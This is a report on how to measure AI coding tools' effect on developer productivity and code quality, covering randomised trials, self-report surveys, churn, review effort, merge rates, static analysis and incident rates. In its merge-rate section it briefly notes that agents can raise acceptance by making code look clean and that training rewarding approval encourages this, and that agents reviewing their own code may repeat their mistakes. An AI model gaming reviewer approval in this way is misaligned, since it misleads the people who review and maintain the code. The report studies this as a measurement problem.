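METR (2026) expects that the refusals and withheld tasks made AI look less helpful than it was, because both removed cases where developers expected it to help most. It therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit, though the bias is limited because these problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks. Differences in quality could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, the trial overstates the benefit if developers write fewer tests when they use AI and understates it if they write more.

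METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, more than it had a year before. That view draws on conversations with participants, and METR treats the trial as only very weak evidence about the size of the change. The refusals are also some evidence, since people gave up paid work to avoid coding by hand. But they show what developers prefer rather than how fast they work, and participants in the first trial also liked their tools, with many still using Cursor afterwards.

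### Hours saved by one person and spent by another

Anyone can finish a task sooner by doing it less well, so time saved is meaningful only if the task and the quality of the result stay the same. Suppose the developer writing the gift-card feature uses an assistant and produces code that works but is longer and harder to follow. A colleague reviews it, and six months later another developer has to change how refunds work.

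| Person | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author, who writes the change | 5 | 3 |
| Reviewer, who checks it | 1 | 2 |
| Maintainer, who later changes the refund code | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

The author has saved two hours, or 40%, and could truthfully report this in a survey. But the reviewer has spent one extra hour and the maintainer two, so the organisation has lost an hour overall. A manager timing only the author's work would miss that loss. Timing the task until it is merged would include some of the reviewer's extra work but not the maintainer's.

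These figures are invented, and only trials that follow code to its next change can show how often real maintainers lose time in this way. The opposite can also happen. An author who uses the assistant to write thorough tests might save no time but make the maintainer's work easier.

METR's first trial partly dealt with this problem. Its projects had strict reviewers, and the developers' reported time included making the corrections those reviewers asked for. Becker and colleagues found that pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, and time spent after review differed little. But the trial did not count the reviewers' hours or any later maintenance. A company with less careful reviewers would have less reason to assume that quality was the same.

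The choice of task matters as much as the quality. Suppose someone's usual 40-hour week of work takes 32 hours with AI, and they spend the other eight building data dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. All of that work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so they can honestly say they worked three times as fast. But they did their usual work only 1.25 times as fast.

Neither figure measures the increase in value. The person would never have spent 80 hours on the dashboards, which suggests that they are worth much less than 80 hours of ordinary work. If they are worth 16 hours of it, the week produced 56 hours' worth of value instead of 40, or 1.4 times as much. Kwa calls such extras "Cadillac tasks", a term coined by METR's Tom Cunningham, and argues that speed on newly chosen tasks always overstates the gain in value.

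### What workers' own estimates can show

METR (2026) made this distinction in a survey conducted between February and April of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. One question asked about speed and three asked about value. The median answer was that AI made people 3 times as fast, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One would expect a gap in this direction if people were using AI for many extra tasks of modest value.

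The value questions used several comparisons with a world without AI. Respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken them without it, how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained. The first and third answers should be consistent, because someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work would have produced about half as much in one month. But the answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find these quantities hard to estimate.

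METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so its sample may be unusual. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR leans only weakly towards the first explanation.

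Looking back to March 2025, the median survey respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times. In METR's trial that spring, developers took longer on average with AI. The survey respondents may still be right, because they were different people doing different work, and value is not the same as time. But the trial shows how easily people who were not getting faster on average could give a plausible estimate of a gain.

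Anthropic's surveys of its own staff raise similar difficulties. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported that Claude made them 50% more productive on average, up from 20% a year earlier. The company cited as rough support a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when it adopted Claude Code, but that measures volume. By March 2026, according to Kwa, staff reported a median output four times what they would have produced without AI. METR suspects that people answering such surveys use the time their present tasks would take by hand as the baseline, as in the example of the threefold week.

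Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included dashboards, exploratory work, and useful but tedious jobs such as documentation and testing. This extra work can be valuable, but staff did not save time on it.

Most kinds of task showed a modest net fall in time spent, but individual answers clustered at opposite ends. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, and described debugging and cleaning up its code or struggling to understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they were testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have given up on. Timing alone would show the same increase for both groups, whereas the interviews also showed the reasons for it.

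The Anthropic answers were not anonymous, and every respondent worked for the company that makes the product. People who felt strongly about Claude may also have been more likely to respond. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) describes how such pressures distort self-reports. People work differently when they know someone is evaluating them, new tools feel faster because they are new, and respondents tend to give the answer they think is expected, especially if management chose the tool.

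Martin Fowler, who writes about software development, accepts these criticisms in *Fragments* (2026) but still gives some weight to developers' opinions. He argues that nobody can measure productivity, so any metric is weak evidence at best. This is a reasonable argument for asking developers, but not for treating their answers as measurements. A survey is a good way to find out what people use AI for, where it frustrates them and what extra work they take on. It is much less reliable for deciding whether they are 20% faster or 20% slower, as the 2025 trial showed.

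METR suggests that future surveys ask about value instead of speed, and that companies prioritize asking managers or productivity researchers over workers. Managers may be less attached to a tool they don't use every day. But a manager who judges staff by how much code they merge could repeat the error of measuring output volume.

People's willingness to pay for AI is another possible check. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit of faster work. It proposes making the choice real by taking away some respondents' access for a month.

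### Designs that could replace the broken trial

A simple way to stop people withholding tasks is to give everyone the same one. In an early study of coding assistants, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers all built the same small web server as quickly as they could, some with GitHub Copilot and some without. Becker and colleagues report that those with Copilot took 56% less time. They also note that most software work looks nothing like this exercise, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Participants could see the tests their code had to pass, so the standard of success was the same for everyone, but only for what those tests covered.

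METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) uses a harder task and drops the group without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

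This design avoids several of the problems that spoiled the earlier trial. Everyone can use AI, and participants can't choose an easier task. The researchers count only the time people actively work, so hours when an agent works alone are excluded. They measure the quality of all the work by the program's running time, which lets them compare how long each group took to reach the same result.

But running time is only one aspect of quality. A participant could speed up the program with code that nobody else can maintain, and it would score as well as maintainable code that ran equally fast. The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and one optimisation task may not be typical of research. Comparing the two models is still useful to an organisation that already uses AI and wants to know whether a better model is worth paying for.

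Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This removes the incentive to withhold particular tasks. According to METR, however, more developers would refuse to take part, because joining could mean giving up AI completely. The estimate would also be less precise. A trial with 57 developers and 800 tasks makes 800 random assignments if it randomises tasks but only 57 if it randomises developers, and it can no longer cancel out differences in skill by comparing each developer's work with and without AI. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules.

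Some alternatives do not need a trial. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code to see whether transcripts could be used to set an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts record what people asked an agent to do, so researchers do not have to rely on people's memories. But without a comparison group, researchers still have to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand and whether anyone would have done it.

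In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), software consultant James Shore adapts METR's original design for companies that want to test their own teams. He points out that features differ in size, so a team can't measure its speed by counting how many it finishes. Comparing the time each task took with the team's own estimate partly corrects for this. If a team used to take three times as long as it estimated and now takes 1.5 times as long, it has doubled its speed, provided that its estimates have not changed.

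The team estimates each task before anyone knows whether AI will be used, because people who expect help from AI would otherwise give lower estimates, which would hide any improvement. The team then randomly assigns the task to one of two ways of working, both defined and practised beforehand. Shore recommends mixing the two kinds of task over the same period instead of comparing months before and after adoption. Companies often reorganise their work when they introduce AI, for example by having business experts work more closely with developers, and in a before-and-after comparison, the resulting improvements would seem to come from the tool. For the same reason, the team should include the reorganisation in both ways of working.

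The comparison needs many tasks, because estimates are erratic. Shore illustrates this with 112 tasks from the video game Star Citizen. Many took almost exactly as long as their estimates, which he takes as a sign that work had expanded to fill the time available. That habit could hide a benefit of using AI. If a developer finishes a four-hour task in two hours and spends the other two polishing it, the recorded time does not change, though the quality may have improved.

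Shore's "without AI" group can also use a small amount of cheap AI, which should make people more willing to take part. Like METR's pilot, the trial would then measure the benefit of the more expensive tools over the cheaper ones. A team could still leave out the tasks it most wants AI for, so it would need to randomise all suitable work as it arrives. It would also need to record the hours of everyone involved, including reviewers, because the author's time savings could again create extra work for a colleague.

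Shore distinguishes delivery speed from productivity, which he defines as the value produced divided by the money spent. His method measures only whether a team finishes its assigned work faster, not whether that work is useful. He measures unintended consequences and business results separately. A company that runs the trial well could learn that its assistant cuts delivery time by a fifth and still not know how easy the next developer will find the code to work with.

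## Do churn, review effort and rework reveal poor work?

A trial like Shore's ends when the team finishes its tasks. To find out what happened to the code afterwards, a company can use its version history and code review records, which it already keeps. It can compute churn, review effort and some kinds of rework from them, so these measures are easy to collect and don't depend on anyone's memory.

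### Computing the three metrics

Version-control software shows which commit last changed any line, so an analyst can compute churn by following a month's new lines for two weeks:

churn = new lines changed or deleted within 14 days ÷ new lines added

Code survival is the share of new lines that remain unchanged after a given time, so a two-week churn of 7% means a two-week survival of 93%. Measuring survival over months also captures rewriting that happens after the first two weeks.

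Small choices of method can change measured churn. Corrections that a reviewer asked for count as churn if the clock starts at the first commit, but not if it starts at the merge. Many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which removes the earlier rewriting from the main history. Unless the software recognises moved text, moving a function to another file looks like deleting it and writing it again. It is therefore safer to compare a team's churn with its own past than with another company's published figure.

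An analyst can use the review record to compute how long a pull request waited for a first response, how long approval took after that, how many comments it received and whether a reviewer formally requested changes. The two durations measure elapsed time, which can be much longer than the time someone spends on the task, as in METR's second trial.

Rework is the hardest of the three to compute, because the version history shows which lines changed but often not why. An analyst can count commits that undo an earlier commit, reopened tickets, and fixes that are labeled with the change they repair. These counts don't measure the hours spent, since a one-line fix may follow two days of searching for the fault.

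### How a steady churn rate can hide more rewriting

Suppose the online shop's team adds 10,000 lines of code a month and rewrites 5% of them within two weeks. The team then adopts an AI assistant.

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines a month | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 |
| Churn | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Lines rewritten | 500 | 2,100 | 4.2 |
| Features finished | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Lines rewritten per feature | 25 | 87.5 | 3.5 |

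The team now rewrites more than four times as many lines as before, and three and a half times as many for each feature it finishes. A manager who looks only at the churn rate will probably not worry, because that rate rose by just two percentage points.

The rate rises so little because it is divided by output volume, so padding can also lower it. If the assistant produced another 12,000 lines that nobody later changed, churn would fall back to 5% (2,100 out of 42,000), although the team would be rewriting just as much as before. Dividing the rewritten lines by finished features avoids this problem, as long as features stay about the same size.

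Even the fourfold rise doesn't show how much time the rewriting takes. If the assistant rewrites 2,000 lines in ten minutes and the developer only has to check them, the whole job may take less time than rewriting 500 lines by hand did.

### Harmless churn and harmful survival

High churn can be a sign of good work. A developer might ask the assistant for three versions of the gift-card screen, show them to customers and delete the two that customers liked less. Two-thirds of that code is gone within two weeks, but the team has learned what its customers prefer with only an afternoon's work. AI makes such prototypes quick to build, so a team's churn may rise just because the team tries more ideas.

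Low churn can be a sign of bad work. Suppose the assistant's refund code is so tangled that developers are afraid to change it. When they need refunds to behave differently, they copy parts of the code elsewhere and add special cases around it. The original lines stay unchanged for years, which looks like success. Churn is also low for code that nobody uses.

A customer's change of mind, a fault and routine tidying can all produce the same churn figure, but only the fault is clear evidence of poor work. A team can remove some of this ambiguity by leaving prototypes out of the count and reading a sample of the rewrites each month to see what caused them.

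The best-known churn series comes from GitClear, which sells software for analysing code history and so benefits from concern about code quality. Its 2024 report *Coding on Copilot* examined 153 million changed lines and projected, before the 2024 data existed, that churn that year would be double its 2021 level. The rise coincided with the spread of AI assistants, but a trend across all code can't show whether AI-written lines caused it.

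Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitClear estimated developers using AI produced roughly four times as much code but only about 12% more real value. GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges that part of the 12% arose because stronger developers were concentrated in the group using AI.

Comparing agents' code with people's code over the same period is more informative than an overall trend. In open-source projects, agents' contributions have been associated with more churn over time than human-written code. This may be because agents' code needs more correction, or because people give agents more experimental work or use them more in young projects, where all code changes quickly. Researchers would need to compare similar tasks within the same project to separate these explanations.

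### Who does the rework

Who has to do the rework can matter more than the total amount. *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden* (Xu et al., 2025) examines open-source projects after GitHub Copilot was introduced. Productivity rose, mainly because less experienced, peripheral contributors produced more. But the code written after Copilot's introduction also needed more rework, which fell on the experienced core developers. They reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code.

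The extra reviews alone probably don't explain such a large drop. Suppose a core developer used to spend 10 hours a week on review and 20 on writing code. Reviewing 6.5% more code at the same pace would take about 40 extra minutes, while writing 19% less would free nearly four hours. Either each review took much longer, or reworking other people's code filled the rest of the time, or these developers wrote less for some unrelated reason.

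The study looked at an early assistant used on volunteer projects, so its percentages may not apply to a company using current agents. But any company can repeat the basic comparison by recording who wrote, reviewed and later rewrote each change. A project's total output can rise while the few people who understand it best do less of their own work, and an average across all developers would not show this.

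### Review effort at hundreds of companies

The fullest evidence on review effort inside companies comes from Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists who used records from Jellyfish, which sells a platform for monitoring engineering teams. The records combine code changes, work tickets, calendars and the use of three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). The 4 August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

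Because the firms adopted AI at different times, their outcomes can be compared using a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between those dates, the change in review time at the second firm is roughly the change the first would have had without agents. If review time rises from 10 hours to 16 at the first firm and from 10 to 11 at the second, the estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 5 hours.

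This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing of adoption depends partly on how long legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. But the estimate would be wrong if firms tended to adopt agents just as they reorganised their teams or hired many new developers.

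In the August version, earlier AI assistants had small effects on code output, and only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which are tickets that close once the work is in live service. Their number did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Larger issues could have hidden a real gain, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take. They found no change in the average predicted time.

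A version dated 14 November extends the data to August 2026 and changes some of these findings. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises its results for 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The sizes of the review effects given below for the August version come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). An AI wrote that article, but Chen and Stratton's abstract confirms that review times, comments and the share of changes needing revision all rose.

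| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The newer estimate is that resolved issues rose 13.7%, which is above the 12% ceiling in the August version, so the claim that agents produce more code but no more finished work at these firms is out of date. The gain is still less than a third of the 44% rise in lines of code, and each resolved issue now involves about 27% more code (1.44/1.137). Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitHub, where releases rose less than code.

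Some of the extra work seems to have gone into pull requests that needed correction. In the August version, according to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests with changes requested rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% to 25%. Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers asked for changes to 13 and accepted the other 87. With agents, the firm opens 123 and reviewers ask for changes to about 31, which leaves 92. The total has risen by 23%, but the number that needed no correction has risen by only 6%.

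Pull requests had not become significantly larger, so reviewers weren't asking for more changes just because each one contained more code. Total lines rose 30% and the number of pull requests rose 23%, so the average pull request was only about 6% longer.

The November version also separates the wait for a reviewer from the review itself. According to Woodruff, the wait was 59.9% longer and the review took 58.5% longer. If the second figure measured hours of attention, total reviewing time would have more than doubled, because there were also 35.7% more pull requests. Yet Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43.4%. The most likely reason is that the recorded review time includes many hours when the reviewer was doing something else. A rise in review time is therefore good evidence of delay but overstates the extra effort.

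### Worse code or stricter reviewers?

Reviewers might request more changes because the code is worse or because their standards have risen. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. If many firms did the same, review would slow even for good changes.

This was one account from 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. A shortage of approvers would explain longer queues better than it would explain more requests for changes, although senior reviewers may ask for more of them. This company introduced its rule in response to faulty code, so even there stricter review and poorer code were not entirely separate explanations.

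Bug reports can partly test whether the code got worse or review became stricter. If only review became stricter, reviewers should catch more faults and users should report fewer, but if only the code got worse, reports should rise. In the November version, bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this to mean that reviewers are catching the extra faults, and withdraws an earlier claim that most teams approve AI-written code without reading it properly.

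That reading is plausible, but bug reports could also stay flat if the rules delay changes without catching anything. The study has no data on outages, and bug reports miss escaped defects. Woodruff also points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Developers may also be checking their own work less. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), also written by an AI, reports that reviewers there faced more pull requests, and that some came from developers who had not read their own code. A developer who writes code by hand finds many mistakes before anyone else sees them. If the same developer submits an agent's first attempt unread, the reviewer finds the mistakes instead.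 Requests for changes would then rise even if the agent made no more mistakes than the developer used to. The code reaching reviewers would be worse, but partly because developers had skipped a check that the company could restore.

The mix of people submitting code may also have changed. If agents mainly help junior staff submit more code, as Copilot did for less experienced contributors in Xu and colleagues' study, the average pull request will need more correction even if each person's code is as good as before.

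Comment counts can overstate human review effort because AI tools write some of the comments. Pipeline Mag reports that these tools wrote 23.3% of review comments in the August version's data. Suppose a firm's reviewers used to write 100 comments on a set of changes and the total is now 135. If AI tools wrote 23.3% of those, people wrote about 104, only slightly more than before. This may not have happened at the firms in the study, but a company that wants to measure human effort should count people's comments separately.

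A company could test whether its reviewers have become stricter by giving them a mix of old and new code without saying when each piece was written or whether AI helped. If they request more revisions to the old code than it received originally, their standards have risen. The company could also check whether revision requests have increased on work that developers still do by hand, since stricter standards would affect that work too.

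### When reviewers stop reading

Shorter review can be a worse sign than longer review. Greiler's *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* describes how review changed at the software company Salesforce when its code volume rose by about 30%. Pull requests often grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 changed lines, and reviews generally took longer each quarter. For the largest pull requests, however, review time levelled off or fell. Salesforce concluded that its reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. An average over all pull requests could miss this, but plotting review time against the size of the change can help reveal it. If a 2,000-line change gets no more review time than a 200-line one, the reviewer may not have read all of it.

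Companies have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff describes a simulation using Chen and Stratton's model, in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These results aren't forecasts to rely on, but a company that believes them will want faster approvals. Time to approval falls whether the company makes code easier to check, through smaller changes and better tests, or lets more changes through unread.

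Teams may use AI review to check more work with the same staff. Newman, Bird and colleagues found that developers rated it as making reviews faster and better, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. This is only an association, since people with the longest queues may have been the keenest to try it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

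An agent that misunderstood a request when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when reviewing the code. The review record would then show a timely review and an approval, but no sign that the code and the review shared the same mistake.

### What a merge rate measures

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that a project accepts, is now a common score for coding agents. It seems close to an outcome metric because someone who knows the project has apparently judged the work good enough to keep. That judgment is stronger evidence of quality when the person reviewed the work carefully.

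Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users). GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. People had reviewed 38.7% of the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, which took a median of 11 minutes to merge, and 87.5% of those from Cursor, which took a median of 4.3 hours. These differences are rough because the sample was small and divided among several agents, but they show that the amount of checking before a merge can vary widely.

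When someone does review an agent's work, it is usually one developer working alone. Raida and Hou, at Rochester Institute of Technology, found this after sorting 25,264 agent pull requests by who reviewed them, according to Note's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. That developer may be careful, and on a one-person project there is nobody else to ask. But if the person who gave the agent its task also approves the result, the merge shows only that this person was satisfied, not that anyone independent found the code correct or easy to follow.

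Approval that looks careful can be misleading too. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' changes contained more redundancy than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving them. If clean-looking code reassures reviewers, an agent can raise its merge rate by improving how its code looks. Training that rewards an assistant for approval directly encourages this.

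Merge rates also depend on the work people give each agent. Suppose agent A gets 80 documentation changes and 20 new features, and reviewers accept 90% of the documentation changes and 60% of the features. Its overall merge rate is 84%. Agent B gets 20 documentation changes and 80 features, and reviewers accept 95% and 65% of them. B is better at both kinds of task, but its overall rate is only 71% because it gets more of the difficult ones. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares five agents separately for each type of task. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't correct for changes that nobody reviewed.

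A low merge rate can also have causes other than poor work. A maintainer may close a sound pull request because someone else has already fixed the problem, the project doesn't want the feature, or nobody has time to read it. Reviewers often give the reason in their comments, but the pull request's final status doesn't include it.

The online shop could make its merge rate more useful by counting only changes that someone other than the requester had reviewed, then tracking how many of those the team had to undo or repair over several months. For example, agents might open 100 pull requests, of which the team merges 85. If an independent colleague had reviewed only 40 of those 85, and the team later repaired 10 of the 40, the shop would have good grounds to trust about 30 changes. It would know very little about the other 45 it merged.

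## What do defect counts and incident rates catch, and what do they miss?

Counting the faults in a merged change seems the most direct way to judge it, but each method of finding faults catches different ones at a different time.

| What gets counted | Who or what finds it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis warning | A program that checks the code without running it | Seconds or minutes |
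| Bug found in review | A colleague or an AI reviewer | Hours or days |
| Reverted change | A team that notices a problem and undoes the change | Hours to weeks after the merge |
| Production incident | Monitoring software or customers | Minutes after deployment, or months for a rare fault |
| Escaped defect | A user, a later developer or nobody | Weeks, months or never |

These categories overlap. If the gift-card code charges some customers twice, it contains an escaped defect from the day it goes live. The same fault becomes an incident if enough customers complain, and leads to a revert if the team restores the old code.

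Static analysis is the fastest check, but it finds only patterns that someone has written a rule for. It would flag an unused variable in the gift-card code but probably not the double charge, because code that charges a card twice can be valid.

### What static analysis finds in AI-written code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran static analysis on 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 public GitHub projects. They identified the commits from traces the assistants leave in a project's history, such as an email address in the author field. All the projects had at least 100 stars and used Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

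The researchers checked the changed files for issues just before and just after each commit. They counted an issue as introduced only if it was absent before and appeared on a line the commit changed. This keeps old problems in the same file from counting against the assistant.

The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to understand or maintain without necessarily breaking it. Examples include unused variables and error handling that silently ignores every failure. Correctness issues made up 6.0%, mostly references to variables that did not exist, and security issues made up 4.7%.

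Only 9.1% of the commits introduced an issue, but those that did introduced an average of 17.5 each. The ranking of the assistants therefore depends on the measure. Gemini had the largest share of commits with an issue (14.8%), but Claude had the most issues per commit (1.95). GitHub Copilot had the smallest share of commits with an issue, and Devin had the fewest issues per commit. People may also use these assistants for different kinds of work, so neither ranking is a fair test of the tools.

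The total also leaves out the issues that AI commits removed. The commits fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. The balance was worse for serious problems. The commits introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. A single total hides this difference because it counts an unused variable the same as an undefined one that crashes the program.

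Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still there. The other 77.3% were not all repaired, because an issue also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the file. The share still present was about the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This may mean that developers fix most issues early and leave the rest, though the older and newer commits also came from different mixes of tools and projects.

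Serious faults did not always get the fastest repairs. In the document tool Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. In Firecrawl, which collects data from websites, an undefined variable remained for 42 days, even though it crashed the program whenever the code containing it ran. Static analysis can detect both problems within seconds, but it helps only if somebody runs it and acts on the warnings.

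Two of the researchers also checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and judged about 86% to be real and the rest to be false alarms.

The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether AI-written code contains more issues than human-written code, or whether those issues last longer. Liu and colleagues omitted the comparison because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a sample of supposedly human commits would include some AI-assisted ones. They also cite earlier research showing that code smells in human-written code can remain for a long time. The 22.7% survival rate might therefore be better or worse than the rate for human-written code.

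Researchers can avoid having to label each commit by comparing projects before and after they adopt AI, alongside projects that have not adopted it. A study by He and colleagues used this approach for 807 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, it found a temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. Complex code may be more likely to contain faults, but measuring complexity does not show how many faults there are.

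Some costs do not appear in static analysis. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh about the long-term costs of using AI. The most common concerns were harm to collaboration, learning and skills (73.0%), problems managing teams (70.1%) and damage to overall system design (68.6%). These are opinions about risk, but a team with no static analysis warnings could have all three problems.

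### Failures per change and failures in total

The most common measure of failure for code in use is DORA's change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate intervention. This rate can fall while the number of failures grows. Suppose the online shop adopts an AI assistant and starts making many more changes, each with at most one defect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 100 | 250 |
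| Defects per change | 5% | 4% |
| Total defects | 5 | 10 |

The average change has become safer, but customers and support staff now face twice as many defects. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra 150 changes achieve. If they bring two and a half times as many useful features, the shop may be happy. If finished features increase only from 20 to 24, defects per feature rise from 0.25 to 0.42.

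The total number of failures matters most to the people who have to deal with them. Even with the same failure rate, twice as many changes would mean twice as many failures. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that growth in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality controls, including testing and its capacity to roll changes back.

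When both the incident rate and the volume of work rise, total incidents rise faster than either. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* cites a report by the software company Cortex in which pull requests per author rose by 20% and incidents per pull request by about 23%. Together, these increases imply about 48% more incidents per author (1.20 × 1.23 = 1.48).

Failure rates also vary more from month to month when a team has few deployments. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* states that many organisations now see swings of three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, argues that AI has amplified these swings. But a team with 50 deployments a month and a constant 4% risk of failure would average two failures a month, and its monthly failure rate would have a standard deviation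 of √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 50), or 2.8 percentage points. By chance alone, it could easily have no failures one month and four in another, so a small team should combine several months before drawing conclusions.

DORA's research linked AI adoption to less stable delivery in both 2024 and 2025. Its 2024 report associated adoption with a 7.2% reduction in delivery stability and a 1.5% reduction in throughput, according to HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost*. The 2025 report drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 people (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). It associated adoption with higher throughput but still with more instability (Sev, 2026, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*). The 2025 report gives these effects in standard deviations of the survey answers, so a company can't convert them into a number of failed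 deployments.

*What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarises DORA's May 2026 report on AI's return on investment as a warning that AI multiplies existing problems in organisations with weak engineering practices. In the report's financial model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). These rates are modelled rather than measured, but they show why volume matters. With 100 deployments a month, the increase means one extra failure. If deployments also rise to 250, monthly failures go from 5 to 15.

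### Why the companies' figures disagree

Three companies that sell software to engineering teams have published quality figures that seem to conflict. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) shows that incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams adopted AI. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted pull requests as in others. But in the July 2026 edition of *AI Engineering Trends*, Jellyfish found that companies with many frequent AI users reverted almost the same share of pull requests as companies with few.

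| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faros, March 2026 | The same teams at their lowest and highest AI use | Incidents per pull request +242.7%, bugs per pull request +28.7% |
| CodeRabbit, December 2025 | 320 pull requests with signs of AI use and 150 without | 10.83 issues per pull request against 6.45 |
| Jellyfish, July 2026 | Companies with more and fewer frequent AI users | Revert rate 4–8% higher, or 0.02–0.04 percentage points |

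All three companies have a commercial interest in their results. CodeRabbit's post recommends its own AI review tool as a remedy for the problems it reports. Faros sells a platform for monitoring and managing AI-assisted engineering, so alarming results help its sales. Jellyfish sells a similar platform that includes tools for increasing AI adoption, so it benefits more from reassuring results. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) ranks such company publications among its weakest evidence. It also argues that differences in method, scope and time horizon explain the conflicting findings on AI productivity. Much of the disagreement about quality has similar causes.

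CodeRabbit counts issues found by an automated review, including unclear names and inconsistent formatting. Jellyfish counts a change only if a team noticed a problem and reverted the change. An unclear name would add to CodeRabbit's count but almost never cause a revert. Revert counts also miss faults that a team repairs with a new change, which may be easier than reverting when an assistant can write the repair in minutes.

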